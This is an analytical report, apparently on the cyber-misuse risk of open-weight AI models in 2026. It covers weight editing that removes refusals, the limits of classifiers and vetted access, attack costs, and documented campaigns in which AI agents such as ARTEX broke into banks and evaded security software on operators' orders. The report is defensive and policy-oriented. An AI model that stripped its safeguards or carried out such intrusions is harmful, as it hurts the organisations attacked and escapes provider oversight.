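All these refusal rates apply to people who only send prompts to a model. Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals, for example by editing the weights with a method called "abliteration". CAISI did not test any such version of GLM-5.2, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The refusal rates matter very little for a user who hosts the model and has some technical skill.

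System-level safeguards are harder to get around, but they work only on servers that the developer controls. On those servers, a separate program called a classifier can check whether both the request and the reply are allowed.

Whoever downloads the weights decides what other software to run with them. Of the protections Z.ai described for GLM-5.3, only the refusal training comes with the download. The screening and monitoring systems can protect Z.ai's own service, but not copies running elsewhere.

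According to UK AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, control who has access, or withdraw the model. UK AISI describes these losses as permanent, because anyone can pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

If someone finds a new jailbreak for a closed model, its developer can block it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it. Moonshot's effort to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro has this weakness, because the weights of K3 had been public since July and users can go back to that model for any skill the new one lacks.

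Some users want open weights for privacy and reliability. UK AISI points out that a privately hosted model sends no data to its developer and that no provider can change or discontinue it. A company that wants to search its own secret source code for flaws has a good reason to prefer such a model to one on a competitor's servers.

A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. This is hard to dispute for models that are already public, but less obvious for the strongest closed models, whose developers still decide who can use them.

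### Registration and vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic don't rely on refusals alone for their most capable hacking models. Both require organisations to register before using them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic used a strict form of this when it restricted Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. Registered users still get a powerful tool, but the developer knows who they are and can end their access.

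Models on general sale get filters instead. Anthropic intends the classifiers on Fable 5 to block requests for prohibited uses, including ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, evading security software and removing stolen data from its owner's devices. Anthropic reasons that these abilities help attackers far more than defenders.

Filters and registration also inconvenience honest users. Fable 5's fallbacks interrupted Moonshot's coding comparison, which had a legitimate purpose. The maintainer of a small open-source project is unlikely to be on a list of selected partners.

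Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 at its launch as a challenge to restricted access, and said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools for defence. Fasano and colleagues partly agree, saying that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders secure their systems.

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, which it used to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. If so, defenders with access to the best closed model have roughly 9 to 15 times as long as those two weeks to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model.

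### What an attempt costs

UK AISI compared the cost of running each open-weight model with the cost of running an older closed model of similar skill. The first two rows give the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network. The last two give average costs on tasks that both models solved every time.

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price ÷ open price |
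|---|---|---|---|
| One network attempt | Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
| One network attempt | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8 |
| One solved task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 | 45 |
| One solved task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as the closed model on the network, and somewhat less than half on the solved tasks. Axios also put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its US rivals. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was dozens of times cheaper, so the very low prices are specific to DeepSeek, not typical of open-weight models in general.

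The main reason is the price of cached input. Because the scaffold resends the conversation on every turn, nearly all the tokens in a long attack are text that the model has already processed. The host can store the results of that processing in a cache and reuse them at a fraction of the cost. In May 2026 DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input to V4 Pro and $0.0145 for cached input, a 120-fold discount. OpenAI's discount on GPT-5.4 mini was tenfold.

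The table works out the cost of a made-up but plausible attempt at the prices that CAISI listed in May.

| Kind of token | Number | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 97 million | $1.41 | $7.28 |
| New input | 2 million | $3.48 | $1.50 |
| Output | 1 million | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Total | 100 million | $8.37 | $13.28 |

Without a cache, the same attempt on V4 Pro would cost about $176. The discount is also why V4 Pro can be cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for a long attack, even though its new input costs more than twice as much.

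UK AISI's figure of $1.19 is lower than the $1.45 that 100 million cached tokens alone would have cost in May, so UK AISI must have used lower prices than the May list. It warns that it calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real cost of the computation may differ. Other hosts set their own prices and may discount cached input less. In the example at May prices, V4 Pro costs about a tenth of the $85 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek is much cheaper than Opus in either case, but the factor of 71 depends on one company's price list in one month.

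UK AISI's costs per solved task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which are the easier ones. On a harder task, V4 Pro may fail repeatedly, and the user pays for each attempt.

Low prices can make up for some unreliability, because a user can afford more attempts. By UK AISI's figures, the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt on the network would cover 71 attempts with V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 1% chance of completing the whole attack each time, 71 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time. But UK AISI has reported no complete attack by V4 Pro. If the model lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, its chance is zero however many attempts the user makes.

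The Chinese price advantage looks much smaller in CAISI's comparisons. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

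CAISI and UK AISI reached such different answers mostly because they chose different US models. CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, so a result close to parity is unsurprising. UK AISI used the strongest closed models from a few months earlier, which are expensive. Most of CAISI's benchmarks also don't test hacking, although V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini tied on its hacking puzzles.

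For an attacker, GPT-5.4 mini is therefore a cheap alternative to V4 Pro, with similar skill on short tasks. The bigger difference is that GPT-5.4 mini runs on servers where OpenAI can filter requests and close accounts, while anyone can download V4 Pro's weights.

Price matters more for the hardest work. Each of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's study cost about $1,000 in computation. A criminal group or small security firm could afford that, but it is enough to discourage casual use.

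### How much memory the models need

A user who doesn't want a company to see the requests has to run the model on hardware they control. The main constraint is memory, because the chips that do the calculations need fast access to the weights. The memory for the weights is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter (2 bytes or 1 byte). Users can round the weights more coarsely, for example to 4 bits, which saves space but lowers quality somewhat. The loss at 8 bits seems small, judging by CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 at that precision.

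The last column below gives the smallest number of H200 chips that can hold the 8-bit version. The H200, one of the Nvidia data-centre chips that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

| Model | Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H200 chips for 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 750 billion | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB | 6 |
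| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 1,104 GB | 552 GB | 276 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the conversation it is working on. In practice, running the 8-bit version of Kimi K3 takes three servers of eight H200 chips each, with 3,384 GB of memory in total. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it fits on one such server.

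Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or less than 4%, for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters. A large host can spread the cost of the memory across many customers, while a private user pays for all of it, even when most of it is idle.

The 2025 budget that Wei and colleagues assumed for an H100 chip comes to no more than about $4.50 an hour. At that rate, 24 chips cost about $108 an hour, or $2,600 a day, and a 20-hour attack would cost around $2,200 if the user ran nothing else on the servers in the meantime. These figures are rough because H200 chips may cost more or less, and prices change.

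Keeping the weights in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper but much slower, removes the need for most of these chips. At 8 bits, the computer has to read about 104 GB for each token K3 writes. If its memory delivers 400 GB a second, K3 writes fewer than four tokens a second and takes about three days to write a million. That is still fast enough for someone with a single target and plenty of time.

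The small Qwen3.8-27B is far easier to run. Its 4-bit version fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory and leaves room for the conversation.

### Who can run what

| Equipment | Models within reach | Outside company involved |
|---|---|---|
| One graphics card | Qwen3.8-27B and other small Qwen models | None |
| One server with eight data-centre chips | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | None if the user owns it, a cloud company if not |
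| Three or more such servers | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None if the user owns them, a cloud company if not |
| An account with a company that hosts the model | Any of them | The host, which can read and filter requests |

A company that hosts a model and charges by the token can screen requests much as a closed developer does. Its safeguards might be stricter or looser than those of the model's developer. CAISI warns that tests through hosted services could give different results from its own, especially on safeguards.

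Customers who rent chips load the model themselves. The rental company knows who is paying and can end the contract, but it doesn't normally see the prompts. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on rented chips, and Irregular tested Kimi K3 on an instance it hosted itself. Universities, medium-sized companies and well-funded criminal groups could also rent chips to run these models.

Someone working alone can realistically choose between a small local model and a large hosted one. The local model is completely private, but the published tests suggest that it is much weaker. MindFort's Qwen model found mostly minor flaws, although extra training has helped similar models on short tasks. The hosted model costs little, but another company handles the requests.

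The Lawfare commentary predicts that this choice will disappear and describes a world in which everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 "on a computer on their desk". The closest open-weight model in December 2026 is GLM-5.3, which needs about 375 GB of memory even at 4-bit precision. A few expensive desktop machines have that much, but nobody has published a test of how well the model hacks at that precision.

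## Recorded use by attackers and defenders

Attackers used DeepSeek models in at least three campaigns in 2026. One broke into company firewalls around the world, another stole customer data from South Korean banks, and the third spied on governments and defence firms. Where investigators know how the attacker reached the model, the attacker used a hosted service rather than a private copy. There is much less evidence on Kimi, and investigators have not tied Qwen to any of these campaigns. Misuse of closed models is more likely to be recorded, because the companies that run them can search their own logs, and nobody can do that for a model on an attacker's own server.

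### Villager, a hacking tool built on DeepSeek

*Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) examines Villager, a penetration-testing tool that the Chinese group Cyberspike published on 23 July 2025. Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but the same tools work without permission. The user types a goal in plain language, and DeepSeek V3 breaks it into subtasks, chooses tools and replans when a step fails. For example, if the target runs WordPress, Villager launches a WordPress scanner. The tools run in temporary containers that wipe their logs after 24 hours.

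The attribution to DeepSeek is solid because it comes from the tool's code. It is less clear whether the model runs locally. Villager sends its requests in OpenAI's standard format, which works with both hosted services and common programs for running a model on private hardware. A test script in the package points to a custom model on one of Cyberspike's servers.

Regalado and Rousseau name no victim. They are concerned partly because criminals have adopted legitimate testing tools before, and partly because Cyberspike's earlier product repackaged a well-known remote-access trojan. They work for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. They count 10,030 downloads in the first 50 days, about 200 a day, but saw only a little over 200 every three days during their own investigation, so interest had probably faded after the launch. The counts also include downloads by curious researchers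 and automated copying. Villager shows that developers were building attack tools on DeepSeek by 2025, but it is not evidence that anyone had used it in a break-in.

### The FortiGate break-ins

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Amazon's security team reported the campaign and said the attacker had used commercial AI services, according to The Hacker News (2026). Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that files the attacker left exposed included prompt histories from Claude and logs suggesting that the attacker had also used DeepSeek.

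CyberInsider, citing an investigation by the security firm Hunt.io, describes one of the break-ins, at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The attacker downloaded the firewall's configuration through a read-only support account, probably decrypted the passwords in it, and got working logins for the company's Windows network. Once inside, the attacker scanned the network and passed the results to a custom server called ARXON. ARXON sent them to DeepSeek and Claude, which wrote step-by-step attack plans and ranked the targets. Both were commercial services, so their providers could in principle have seen the requests.

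We don't know how the two models divided the work, so we can't tell how much DeepSeek added. Amazon found that the attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords with no second factor, and saw no use of FortiGate vulnerabilities. A model's score on an exploit-writing test is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be in a campaign like this. Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, which suggests that the main benefit of AI was scale.

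### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

The two best-documented cases both involve ARTEX, an agent scaffold for penetration testing. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). A planner agent decides what to do next, worker agents run the hacking tools, and all of them share a record of their findings. The developer stopped publishing the source code on 8 October. As with open weights, this did not remove the more than 12,000 copies that other people had already made.

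From late September to early October, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) is the main source on the campaign. Coker (2026) explains in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address. The server there hosted a copy of ARTEX and a publicly accessible folder. A document in the folder led to a second server, which held ARTEX configuration files and session histories. The attacker used ARTEX, running mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services, including one that brokers use to check the progress of loans.

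Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so this was probably hosted use, although the weights were public. The attacker used V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek had released a few weeks earlier, and did not need the largest open-weight model or one with a known cyber score.

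The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding agents, but ran some sessions on GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Headlines about the campaign also named Claude, but finding Claude Code on an attacker's server doesn't by itself show which model the attacker used.

Configuration files are strong evidence of which model the attacker used, but CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker asked for résumé help in one session and gave details implying two different ages, 19 and 26.

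The scale of the attacks is also uncertain. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that they affected seven institutions and at least 68,000 people. A week later the regulator counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The later figure covers all suspected AI-agent attacks on the sector that month, so it may include firms that this attacker did not attack. The US House Homeland Security Committee has since cited the breaches as a warning about DeepSeek, but it relies on public reports, so it adds no independent confirmation.

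### Vapor Panda

The second ARTEX case involves a Chinese state-backed group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) ties the group to DeepSeek and to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike hasn't identified. The campaign began on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence firms, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them.

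*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) also repeats press comments that about 70% of the targets showed signs of intrusion, which would be at least 140 organisations. That figure is hard to reconcile with nine unless it counts much weaker signs, so nine is the safer number.

The evidence again comes from the attackers' carelessness. Their ARTEX server exposed its files from time to time, including transcripts of the agents at work. The transcripts mark each instruction from the human operator, which distinguishes the operator's actions from the agents'. The agents scouted networks, tried to exploit known weaknesses and switched to another route when one failed. The operator stepped in at decision points, for example to request a particular piece of malicious code or the passwords of network administrators. It is still unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek itself or used a hosted service.

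In one break-in, the planner agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. That is 14 times the limit that UK AISI and CAISI set for each attempt on a simulated network, so the tests may understate what a persistent attacker can do with these models. If 98% of those tokens were cached, reading them would have cost about $70 at DeepSeek's May prices for V4 Pro.

Unlike the agents in most published tests, these agents faced security software, and the operator told them to avoid it. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told them to look for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's monitoring product. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in reporting that detail, but the tactic is sensible.

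None of the techniques was new. In one case the agents used authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. DeepSeek's lag of some months behind the best US models matters little for attacks like these.

ARTEX has other users. Microsoft blames Storm-0940 for an attack on the software company ConnectWise and says the group sometimes gained privileged access within three hours, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists several more groups. These cases aren't evidence about DeepSeek, because ARTEX can run on other models.

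The evidence of Kimi's use is little more than a headline from Straiker, where Regalado and Rousseau work, announcing that a group called CyberCartel used Grok, Kimi and Claude models against Latin American banks. It doesn't establish what Kimi did or how the group got access to it.

### Why private use rarely shows up

Companies that run closed models see every request, so they can find misuse without waiting for a victim to report it. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that were using ChatGPT to develop malware. OpenAI's findings overlapped with a security firm's report on spear phishing against diplomats in South Korea.

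When an attacker runs DeepSeek or Kimi on their own machines, no provider can notice the activity, so investigators depend on the attacker's mistakes. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment company, notes that programs such as Claude Code leave prompt logs on the computers where they run. Investigators can read those logs only if they get into the computer or the attacker leaves it open, as happened with both ARTEX campaigns.

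A company that hosts an open-weight model has logs, but a small reseller has less reason than OpenAI to search them and publish what it finds. If a reseller passes requests on to DeepSeek, DeepSeek may see only the reseller's account.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that several criminal groups had relied on Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks. Attackers may have preferred Claude, but the record would lean toward it in any case because its provider has good logs. If investigators identified the model in 1% of the break-ins that used a private copy, there would be about a 60% chance that fifty such break-ins left no recorded case. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that attackers aren't using a model.

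Providers can't see how attackers use a model that runs locally, but victims can still detect the scanning, the stolen passwords and the malicious files. One security executive therefore overstated the case in telling Axios that attackers with a local model have "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Local use mainly hides which model the attacker used, so a break-in with a local Qwen model may already be on record without any mention of Qwen.

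Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that logging had deterred attackers, because those using closed models risked exposing their methods and targets. In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent in June 2026, and a black market in access to open-weight models would follow. The autumn cases fit this only in part. The South Korean attacker bought access to an open-weight model, but through a reseller that could have kept logs, and also used Grok, which is closed. No published case shows an attacker choosing an open-weight model to avoid logs. But a careful attacker who did so would be the least likely to be caught, so the known cases may overrepresent careless attackers.

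A lack of skill may also have limited attackers. In June a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken, but that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good.

### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026 researchers disclosed several critical vulnerabilities, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform for storing and building code. Some people called the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. He wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed, even after the release of GLM-5.3.

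On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster. He still thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. For example, an attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would also have to get people to visit a malicious page.

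Nothing in this ties the October disclosures to Chinese models. Lambert presents them as a sign of the cyber risks of AI in general. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since late August, so the timing is consistent with its use, but it is equally consistent with the use of closed models. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had already found thousands of flaws with a closed model. A disclosure is also not an attack, and often means that a defender found the flaw first. On 23 October CrowdStrike judged that obstacles to turning PHP2Shell into a working attack would probably limit its immediate widespread use.

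### Why defenders turn to open-weight models

Closed models' refusals and vetting also shut out some defenders, who may need a working exploit to assess a flaw, or help analysing an intruder's code. They can use an open-weight model immediately, and running it on their own machines keeps the evidence in-house, which matters when the logs of a break-in contain passwords and customer records.

Saxe thinks it is a mistake to restrict Mythos Preview while anyone can run GLM-5.2 privately. He argues that governments and companies should focus on getting strong models to defenders, even if some attackers get them too. His reason is that defenders have used frontier models to fix flaws much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. He made this argument in June, before the ARTEX campaigns, in which attackers mostly used known weaknesses. Better bug-finding does little to protect organisations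 from weaknesses such as keys that haven't been changed since 2022.

There is some evidence that the open-weight models are good enough for defensive work. The security firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating incidents, and that it was the first open-weight model the firm would recommend for near-frontier security work. Z.ai's use of GLM-5.3 to search for flaws is a larger example, but Z.ai sells the model.

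South Korean banks have another reason to run a model locally. They must keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, which limits their use of external AI services. Lee reports that after the breaches, the head of the Financial Services Commission said banks would have to use AI to defend against AI, and that the government was considering loosening the rules. A bank that ran an open-weight model inside its own network would depend less on the rules changing.

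Defensive use is hard to count for much the same reason that attacks are. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track because a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products. A security team may therefore be using Qwen or DeepSeek without knowing it.
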